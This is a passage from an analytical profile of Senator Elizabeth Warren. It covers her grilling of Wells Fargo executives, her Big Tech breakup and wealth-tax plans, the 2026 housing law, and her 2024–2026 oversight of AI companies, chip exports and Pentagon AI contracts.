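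Mary Jo White, who had succeeded Walter, defended settlements in a June letter. American Banker's *SEC's White Defends Agency's Policy Amid Too Big to Jail Concerns* quotes her as saying that they return money to investors faster and save resources for "the next fraud". Later that month, White announced that the SEC would demand admissions of wrongdoing in some cases. Warren can claim only part of the credit, because the federal judge Jed Rakoff had already rejected SEC settlements with Citigroup and Bank of America, as NPR's *Watch Sen. Elizabeth Warren Grills Regulators on Taking Banks to Trial* (2013) pointed out. An appeals court ruled in 2014 that he had demanded too much in the Citigroup case.

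### Wells Fargo, 2016 and 2017

In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million in penalties, including $100 million imposed by the CFPB, because employees trying to meet sales quotas had opened as many as two million accounts without customers' permission. The bank had fired about 5,300 people, and its chief executive, John Stumpf, said publicly that he was accountable.

Warren began by asking Wells Fargo CEO John Stumpf whether he had resigned, returned any of his pay or fired a single senior executive, according to the transcript *Questioning Wells Fargo CEO, John Stumpf at Banking Committee Hearing* (2016). When he tried to explain, she repeated each question until the answer was plainly no.

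Wells Fargo measured cross-selling by the number of products each household held, and aimed for eight when other big banks averaged fewer than three. Warren produced transcripts of twelve quarterly calls with investors from 2012 to 2014 and said Stumpf had promoted the cross-selling figures in all of them. The figure he quoted rose from 5.98 products per household in April 2012 to 6.17 two years later. Stumpf had held an average of 6.75 million shares while their price rose by about $30, a gain of just over $200 million.

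Her multiplication is correct, but it cannot show how much of the gain came from false accounts, because bank shares in general rose in those years. She said only that the sales figures had helped. The investor calls were better evidence than the share price, because the false accounts earned the bank very little in fees and were useful mainly for making its sales figures look good.

Stumpf denied that there had been a "massive fraud". He said 1 percent of the staff had done wrong and that cross-selling meant "deepening relationships" with customers. Warren also asked about Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the division responsible and retired that July with more than $90 million in stock and options. Stumpf had never considered firing her. He did not want to influence the board, so he refused to say whether she should lose any of the money. Warren reminded him that he chaired the board.

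Stumpf resigned three weeks later, and the bank eventually took back or cancelled more than $60 million in pay from both him and Tolstedt individually. Tolstedt later pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation in 2023. Senators from both parties had joined Warren in pressing Stumpf. The Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo CEO faces bipartisan wrath during fiery Senate panel hearing* (2016) described nearly five hours of criticism, and a Cornell law professor who had testified before the committee told the paper that such unanimity was "definitely a first".

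In October 2017 Warren used the same method on Stumpf's successor, Tim Sloan, who had been the bank's finance chief during part of the scandal. She brought a binder of investor calls in which he too had promoted the sales figures. He had told a newspaper in 2013 that he was "not aware" of excessive pressure on staff, but according to the bank's own report, he already knew about the problems. Warren told him that he had been "at best" incompetent and "at worst" complicit, and that he should be fired, according to her Senate office's *Senator Warren to Wells Fargo CEO* (2017).

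Sloan replied that he had taken responsibility and was improving the bank. TribLive's *Senators question whether Wells Fargo CEO is the right person to lead* reports that he pointed to the lowest staff turnover in more than four years. The bank had also rehired 1,780 people who had left during the scandal. When Warren asked whether he could rule out firing anyone as part of a planned $4 billion cost cut, he said he could not. He stayed as chief executive until March 2019. Warren had also called on the Federal Reserve to remove the directors who served during the scandal. In February 2018 the bank agreed to replace four directors, and the Fed barred it from growing, a restriction that lasted until 2025.

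### The plan to break up technology companies

Warren announced her presidential campaign on 9 February 2019 and became known for the number and detail of her policy plans. One of the most ambitious, *Here's How We Can Break Up Big Tech* (2019), came out a month later. In it, she compared the largest online platforms to the railways of a century earlier, whose owners could favour their own businesses over others that depended on the tracks.

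The first part needed a new law. It would cover companies that run an online marketplace, an exchange or another platform connecting third parties, with different rules according to size:

| Company's annual global revenue | May it also sell on its own platform? | Must it treat all users fairly? |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion or more | No | Yes |
| $90 million to $25 billion | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a small firm sells a popular coffee machine on Amazon. Amazon can see how well the machine sells, make a similar one under its own brand and list it higher in the search results. Under Warren's plan, Amazon could run the marketplace or sell its own brand there, but not both. Google would have to separate its search engine from its other businesses. Regulators, state attorneys general and injured competitors could sue companies that broke the rules, which would also pay a fine of 5 percent of their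 annual revenue. For Amazon, which took in $233 billion in 2018, that would have been more than $11 billion.

The second part relied on existing competition law. Warren promised to appoint regulators who would try to undo Amazon's purchases of Whole Foods and Zappos, Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and Google's purchases of Waze, Nest and DoubleClick.

In *Elizabeth Warren's Plan to Break Up Big Tech Would Be Bad*, an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Harsanyi (2019) objected that the plan would let government pick winners and losers. That criticism fits the list of mergers better than the revenue threshold, which would apply to any company of the same size. Banning a platform's own products does have drawbacks, though, because shoppers often like a store's own brand for being cheap, and the ban would apply even where the platform had treated its rivals fairly.

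The merger plan also depended on the courts. The Federal Trade Commission sued in 2020 to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled against the agency, finding it had not proved that the company, now called Meta, still held a monopoly.

### The wealth tax

Warren proposed an annual tax on rich households' net worth, in addition to income tax. The rate would be 2 percent on net worth between $50 million and $1 billion, and 3 percent on anything above that. A household worth $60 million would pay $200,000 a year, because only the $10 million above the threshold would be taxed. A household worth $2 billion would pay $49 million, with $19 million due on the first billion and $30 million on the second. If the $2 billion earned 5 percent that year, the tax would equal about half of the return.

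Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, Berkeley economists who advised Warren, estimated that about 75,000 households would pay her wealth tax and that it would raise $2.75 trillion over ten years. They assumed that avoidance and evasion would hide 15 percent of the taxable wealth. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, and Natasha Sarin, a law professor, thought this far too optimistic. They pointed out that the estate tax raises much less than figures for the wealth of the rich would suggest, because families use trusts and report low values for assets that are rarely sold.

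The critics had some support from experience abroad, where twelve rich countries had a wealth tax in 1990 but only four did in 2017. Saez and Zucman replied that European taxes had started at much lower levels of wealth, had exempted many assets and had been easy to escape by moving. Warren's plan had few exemptions, more money for audits and a 40 percent tax on wealth above $50 million for anyone who gave up US citizenship. Those features would reduce avoidance, but private companies would still be hard to value every year, so the revenue estimate was the weakest part of the plan. The tax might also be unconstitutional, because the Constitution requires "direct" taxes to be divided among the states by population, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule covers a tax on net worth. Warren introduced the tax as a Senate bill in 2021, but Congress has not passed it.

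### The rise and end of the campaign

Warren's support grew through the summer of 2019. In early October she briefly overtook Joe Biden in an average of national polls, with about 27 percent. By December she had fallen to around 15 percent.

Health care probably explains part of the fall. Warren backed Medicare for All, which would replace private health insurance with a government plan, and rivals pressed her to say how she would pay for it. On 1 November she proposed $20.5 trillion in new federal spending over ten years, with no tax increase on the middle class. Her proposal doubled the wealth tax on fortunes above $1 billion to 6 percent, so a household worth $2 billion would have owed $79 million. Two weeks later she said she would start with an optional government plan and seek the full change by her third year in office. Moderates still thought the plan too costly, while some on the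 left saw the delay as a retreat.

Her claims of Native American ancestry had also drawn attacks since the 2012 race. She had listed herself as a minority in a directory of law professors from 1986 to 1995, relying on family stories, but a *Boston Globe* investigation in 2018 found that this had played no part in her hiring. That October she released a DNA test showing a distant Native American ancestor. The Cherokee Nation criticised the test, and she apologised to the tribe in early 2019.

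In February 2020 Warren came third in Iowa, fourth in New Hampshire and Nevada, and fifth in South Carolina. She won none of the fourteen states that voted on 3 March and finished third in Massachusetts, behind Biden and Bernie Sanders. She withdrew on 5 March. Nine days later Biden, who had voted for the 2005 bankruptcy act over her objections, endorsed her plan to undo much of it.

### Ranking member and the 2026 housing law

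Warren became the Banking Committee's ranking member by seniority in January 2025, after two senior Democrats on the committee, Sherrod Brown and Jon Tester, lost their seats in November 2024. Two more, Jack Reed and Mark Warner, already held the top Democratic posts on other committees and could not hold a second. Dayen reported that Wall Street lobbyists had urged Warner to switch to Banking to keep Warren out, but that he had declined. Dayen's anonymous sources said Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell had joined the effort, which the Fed denied.

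Republicans had 13 of the committee's 24 seats, and its new chair, Tim Scott of South Carolina, controlled the agenda. Housing was one subject he and Warren could agree on. In July 2025 the committee approved the first version of what became the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act. The final act combines about four dozen measures, most of which already had sponsors from both parties. They include steps to simplify building rules, make factory-built homes easier to produce, and encourage towns to relax their zoning.

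Its most disputed provision bars large investors from owning more than 350 single-family homes, with exceptions that include houses built to rent. The White House wanted the limit, and Warren supported it. An earlier Senate version would also have penalized investors who didn't sell the houses they built to rent within seven years. Much of the housing industry withdrew its support, and one developer said the rule had frozen construction of such homes. Congress dropped the seven-year rule, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan housing package OK’d in Senate; House up next* (2026).

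The Senate passed the final bill by 85 votes to 5 and the House by 358 to 32. President Trump refused to sign it, to protest the Senate's failure to pass an unrelated voter identification bill, but it became law on 11 July 2026, as ABC News' *Senators celebrate bipartisan housing bill becoming law despite Trump's refusal to sign* (2026) reported.

The act is good evidence that Warren can negotiate with Republicans, including over an idea that Trump also supported. She accepted provisions that many of them favoured, such as a higher cap on certain bank investments and a temporary ban on a digital dollar issued by the Federal Reserve. In a Fox News article, *The Housing Bill Is Law Without Trump* (2026), she said the law would not have happened without Scott's leadership, but she overstated its effect when she wrote that it "stops private equity from buying up single-family homes". Investment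 firms can still buy houses up to a limit, and can exceed it with houses built for renting.

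## Oversight of AI companies, chips and military AI, 2024 to December 2026

Congress has no single committee for artificial intelligence, and Warren's two main committees each handle parts of it. The Banking Committee oversees export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, so it has a say in which AI chips American companies may sell abroad. It also oversees the regulators responsible for financial stability, and banks, insurers and investment funds are lending heavily for data centres. The committee oversees the SEC too, and companies must file their accounts with that agency before they sell shares to the public. The Armed Services Committee covers military purchasing, and senators often attach other measures to its annual defense bill because Congress passes that bill every year.

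Antitrust law and general rules for AI safety belong mainly to other committees. On those subjects Warren has relied on letters, speeches and public statements.

### Market power, debt and bailouts

In 2024 Warren backed a Justice Department antitrust investigation of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train and run large AI models. Investigators were reportedly asking whether Nvidia penalised customers who also bought from its rivals. Nvidia said it won business on merit.

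Warren turned to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in November 2025, after its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government guarantee, or "backstop", the loans that pay for data-centre chips. Such a guarantee lowers the interest rate a lender charges. On a $10 billion loan, for example, a drop from 9 percent to 5 percent would save the company $400 million a year. Shareholders would still keep any profit, even though taxpayers would owe the lender if the business failed.

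Friar withdrew the word within hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. Warren wrote to Sacks anyway on 18 November. She said OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the economy so that the government would have "no choice but to step in", according to *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025), a press release from the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic staff.

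The White House did not reply. In January 2026 Warren wrote to OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, whose company had promised to spend nearly $1.4 trillion over eight years and had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025. The Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026) lists OpenAI's earlier written requests, including one for tax credits and loans to companies building AI infrastructure. These requests support her charge that OpenAI wanted subsidies. Her suggestion that it was planning for a bailout was an inference, and Altman had already denied the most direct version of it.

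In a speech on 22 April 2026, Warren compared AI borrowing to the mortgage lending that led to the 2008 crisis. Before that crisis, lenders sold risky loans in packages so complicated that nobody knew who would bear the losses. She argued that AI companies now borrow from private credit funds, which lend to businesses outside the banking system but themselves borrow from banks. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Remarks at Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Event Highlighting Economic and Financial Risks* (2026), she says the industry took in $20 billion in 2025 and needs about $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to justify its spending. Revenue would have to multiply by about two and a half every year for five years to reach that level.

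Missing that demanding target would not necessarily cause another financial crisis like the one in 2008. The dot-com crash of 2000 wiped out trillions of dollars in share value without bringing down the big banks, because shareholders took most of the losses. Some of the largest spenders on AI, such as Microsoft and Google, can also draw on profits from other businesses. Warren's comparison therefore depends on how much AI debt the banks hold, directly or through the funds they lend to.

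In June, Warren and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Bubble Transparency Act. It would require the Office of Financial Research, a data-gathering office in the Treasury, to collect figures from banks, insurers, private credit funds and others on their AI-related loans and shares. A council of financial regulators would then publish a report on how an AI crash could spread and recommend ways to reduce the danger.

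If a bank lends $100 million to a private credit fund, and the fund lends $80 million of it to a data-centre builder, the bank's accounts show only a loan to a fund. A regulator has to combine the bank's and the fund's records to see that the builder's failure would hurt the bank.

The bill would not limit any lending. Warren had asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in January to start a similar inquiry, but the Treasury would not confirm that it would do so, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Ahead of Committee Hearing on AI and the American Dream* (2026). The bill's main practical difficulty would be deciding what to count, since a loan to Microsoft may pay for data centres or for something else.

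Warren also proposed a tax on AI to pay for education and apprenticeships, and a new digital regulator to enforce antitrust, consumer protection and privacy law. In the April speech, she said Congress should have its reforms ready before a crash, because the CFPB could not have been created without work done before 2008.

### The Anthropic share listing

In June 2026 Warren asked the SEC to delay the share listing of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which by then owned the AI company xAI. On 27 October she wrote to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, about its planned share listing. She asked whether the company's safety controls were keeping up with its models, how the money it raised would affect the risks, and which of its spending commitments it could not cancel. She wanted answers by 3 November, before the shares went on sale, according to 杨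 (2026), in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注*, an article on the Chinese news site DoNews.

She also asked how much of Anthropic's revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to it. Large technology companies invest in AI developers and also do business with them. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer spends all of it on the cloud company's computing services, the cloud company reports new sales even though no outside customer has paid for anything.

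The company's filings showed nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, most extending into the 2030s. Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, argued that ordinary investors and retirement savers would bear the losses if the company could not pay. Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat* (2026) reported that Warren and other critics warned of a threat to the wider financial system.

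The listing went ahead on 19 November. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and the shares closed 17 percent higher on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). The strong demand does not show whether the company can meet its commitments, but a company does not have to repay money it raises by selling shares, so the sale made Anthropic less dependent on the kind of debt that worried Warren in April. It also exposed more small investors to the company's fortunes.

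### Military contracts

Warren's work on military AI began in December 2024 with a bill on competition, introduced with Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican. It would require the Defense Department to award large AI and cloud contracts competitively and bar suppliers from training commercial models on the department's data without permission. The concern is that a supplier that controls the military's data becomes expensive to replace, even if it later raises its prices.

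She raised the same concern in September 2025 about a contract worth up to $200 million for Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok had recently produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk had also had access to sensitive contracting data while working for the government, and a former Pentagon contracting official said the award "came out of nowhere". Warren asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he was in government, according to her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok”* (2025). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic received contracts with the same ceiling that summer, which weakens the suggestion of special treatment but leaves her question about Grok's reliability unanswered.

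In February 2026 the Pentagon agreed to allow Grok in classified systems. Warren wrote again in March, citing reports that the National Security Agency had found security problems in Grok that other models did not have. She asked for the agreement and an account of what the department had done to prevent leaks.

By then a larger dispute had begun. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. In January Hegseth ordered the department to contract only with AI companies that allowed "any lawful use". On 24 February he reportedly threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force it to provide its services, unless it dropped its limits within three days. Anthropic refused. The department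 applied the label in early March and gave its offices and contractors 180 days to stop using Claude in defense work.

Warren wrote to Hegseth on 23 March that this appeared to be retaliation and that the department could have ended the contract instead (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, 2026). She also found the department's threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger.

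The government has defended the designation in court as lawful and based on national security, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. Pentagon officials said they had no interest in the two uses Anthropic had ruled out, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. A supplier can be both hard to replace and unreliable, so the two threats are less contradictory than Warren made them sound. Her better argument comes from the law behind the designation, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a national security system. An open disagreement over contract terms does not easily fit that description.

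On the day Hegseth announced the label, OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified work. OpenAI says the agreement protects the same limits that Anthropic wanted. Warren pointed to words such as "intentionally" in the ban on domestic surveillance. For instance, if the military buys a commercial database of phone locations to follow foreign agents and the data also covers millions of Americans, the military could say that any tracking of them was unintended.

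In May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Warren wrote to Hegseth and seven chief executives on 6 July to ask what the contracts prohibited. She told Hegseth that, despite earlier requests from Congress, his department had given no details beyond the phrase "lawful operational use", according to MeriTalk.

### Safety and the call for a pause

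Warren's first big fight over general AI rules was about whether states could make their own. In November 2025 she and Ed Markey, the other Massachusetts senator, urged Democrats to oppose any annual defense bill that blocked state AI laws. Technology companies wanted a single national standard instead of up to fifty different ones. Markey and Warren replied that Congress had repeatedly failed to pass rules, so blocking the states would give companies a "multi-year holiday" from oversight. Congress left the ban on state laws out of that year's bill.

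She went further on 16 September 2026 in a statement titled "Senator Warren Calls for Pause in Advanced AI Development", carried by Targeted News Service. It began with the claim that the American people must decide the future of artificial intelligence. The day before, Vermont senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, had called for stronger AI oversight at an event in Washington (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*).

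Warren made her call in a press statement. Sanders had already gone further, announcing a bill with Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, meaning systems that humans could not control. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

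The main objection to an American pause is that Chinese developers would carry on and catch up. For that reason, Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China. Warren's proposed chip controls could slow Chinese developers but would not bind them to any safety rules.

On 2 November Warren made the narrower point on Substack that the most advanced models "are not exempt from the laws already on the books", and compared them to chemicals that companies may not dump in rivers. She added that Congress should do more to protect people. The comparison supports holding companies responsible for harm but does not by itself justify a pause, since a chemical company may keep producing if it follows the rules. A month later Warren said she would fight in the next Congress to "rein in unlimited development" of AI.

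### Chip exports and the Nvidia inquiry

Warren has made the most progress with Republicans on chips. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, partly to keep them from the Chinese military. The Trump administration later loosened the rules, and in December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued for such sales. He says a ban gives Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei a protected home market, while sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and software and help pay for Nvidia's research. David Feith, who served on Trump's National Security Council until 2025, told the Banking Committee in June 2026 that the chips would help China's military and domestic repression, and would help Chinese cloud companies win customers abroad.

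The value of a ban on selling Nvidia chips to China depends largely on how soon Chinese factories can make good substitutes in large numbers. If that is years away, each Nvidia chip adds computing power that China could not otherwise get. If it is close, a ban reduces American companies' sales and gains little time.

Warren has co-sponsored three bills on the subject, each with at least one Republican. She described them at the June hearing, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026).

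| Bill | Warren's partners | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Jim Banks (Republican) | Ban exports of advanced AI chips to China |
| MATCH Act | Pete Ricketts (Republican), Andy Kim (Democrat) | Keep China from buying the equipment to make such chips itself |
| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton (Republican) | Make it possible to track smuggled chips |

Warren had invited Huang to that hearing, but he declined. On 23 July she then demanded records from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Agencies can usually ignore a senator's letter, but the act requires the Commerce Department to hand over information it has obtained under the export rules when the chair or ranking member of the relevant committee asks for it.

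Her demand concerned a gap in the rules for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Huawei had used a front company to order what may have been millions of advanced chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. In January 2025 BIS told foundries to presume that advanced chips needed an export licence unless the foundry had checked the customer. That presumption relied on the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for such chips worldwide.

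The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the AI Diffusion Rule, which it considered too burdensome for American companies and insulting to friendly countries. It promised a replacement but more than a year later had not issued one. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), Warren told Kessler that a foundry could therefore once again make chips for an unvetted middleman in a third country without a licence. The administration's complaints about the old rule, even if fair, do not explain why it left this gap open.

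Huang appeared before the committee on 3 December, after Congress had spent weeks on allegations of chip diversion. Many questions concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company and one of Nvidia's biggest customers. Warren accused Huang of lying when he said that there was no evidence of smuggling and that he had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, some of which have reportedly turned up at a data-centre project in Shanghai. She also said Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China, including to military companies. In her opening statement, she accused the Commerce Department of clearing Nvidia's exports and reportedly silencing investigators looking into Megaspeed (YubaNet, *Warren Opening Statement at Jensen Huang Hearing*, 2026).

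Huang denied lying and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Curi (2026) reported in *The Nvidia scandal is Elizabeth Warren's moment* that Warren kept reminding him he was under oath and raised possible fraud, securities and export-control offences. "You said I know where they went," she told him.

Warren's charges mix exports that the Commerce Department approved with chips illegally diverted to China. The approved exports may have been unwise, but approval generally makes them legal. Federal prosecutors have alleged that smugglers moved billions of dollars' worth of chips and servers to China. Even if they prove this, a fraud case against Huang would also have to show that he knew his assurances were false when he gave them. Warren cited Nvidia's donations to Trump's inauguration and White House ballroom as a possible reason for lax enforcement, but she offered no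 evidence of a bargain.

The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who is due to testify on 17 December, according to CBS News' *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*. *Senate banking committee subpoenas Howard Lutnick* (Carter, 2026) reported that he agreed to a public hearing after a dispute over when and how he would appear. Warren had asked the committee's chair, Tim Scott, in June to call Lutnick to a hearing on AI.

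In early December negotiators were considering adding all three chip bills to the annual defense bill. Congress left similar restrictions out of the 2025 version, and Warren blames Huang's lobbying. She also argues that Nvidia's importance to the economy is itself a reason to break up the company. Size alone does not violate antitrust law, so a breakup would require either a court finding that Nvidia had abused its position or a new statute.

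### After the midterms

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Warren expects to become chair of the Banking Committee in January. As chair, she will be able to set hearings on AI debt and chip exports, and with a Democratic majority on the committee she could pursue subpoenas without Republican votes. Curi reported that the subpoenas could extend to Nvidia's board. The committee also handles nominations to run BIS, so she could press nominees on enforcement before they take office.

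Senate Democrats have also elected her to chair their Steering Committee, which helps decide who sits on which committees. That gives her some influence over the committees that handle antitrust and AI safety, though she has no seat on them.

Passing laws will be harder because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them. The chip bills have Republican sponsors, but a pause on advanced AI would probably face much stronger opposition. Warren will not chair the Armed Services Committee, so she will still need its support to force the Pentagon to hand over its AI contracts.
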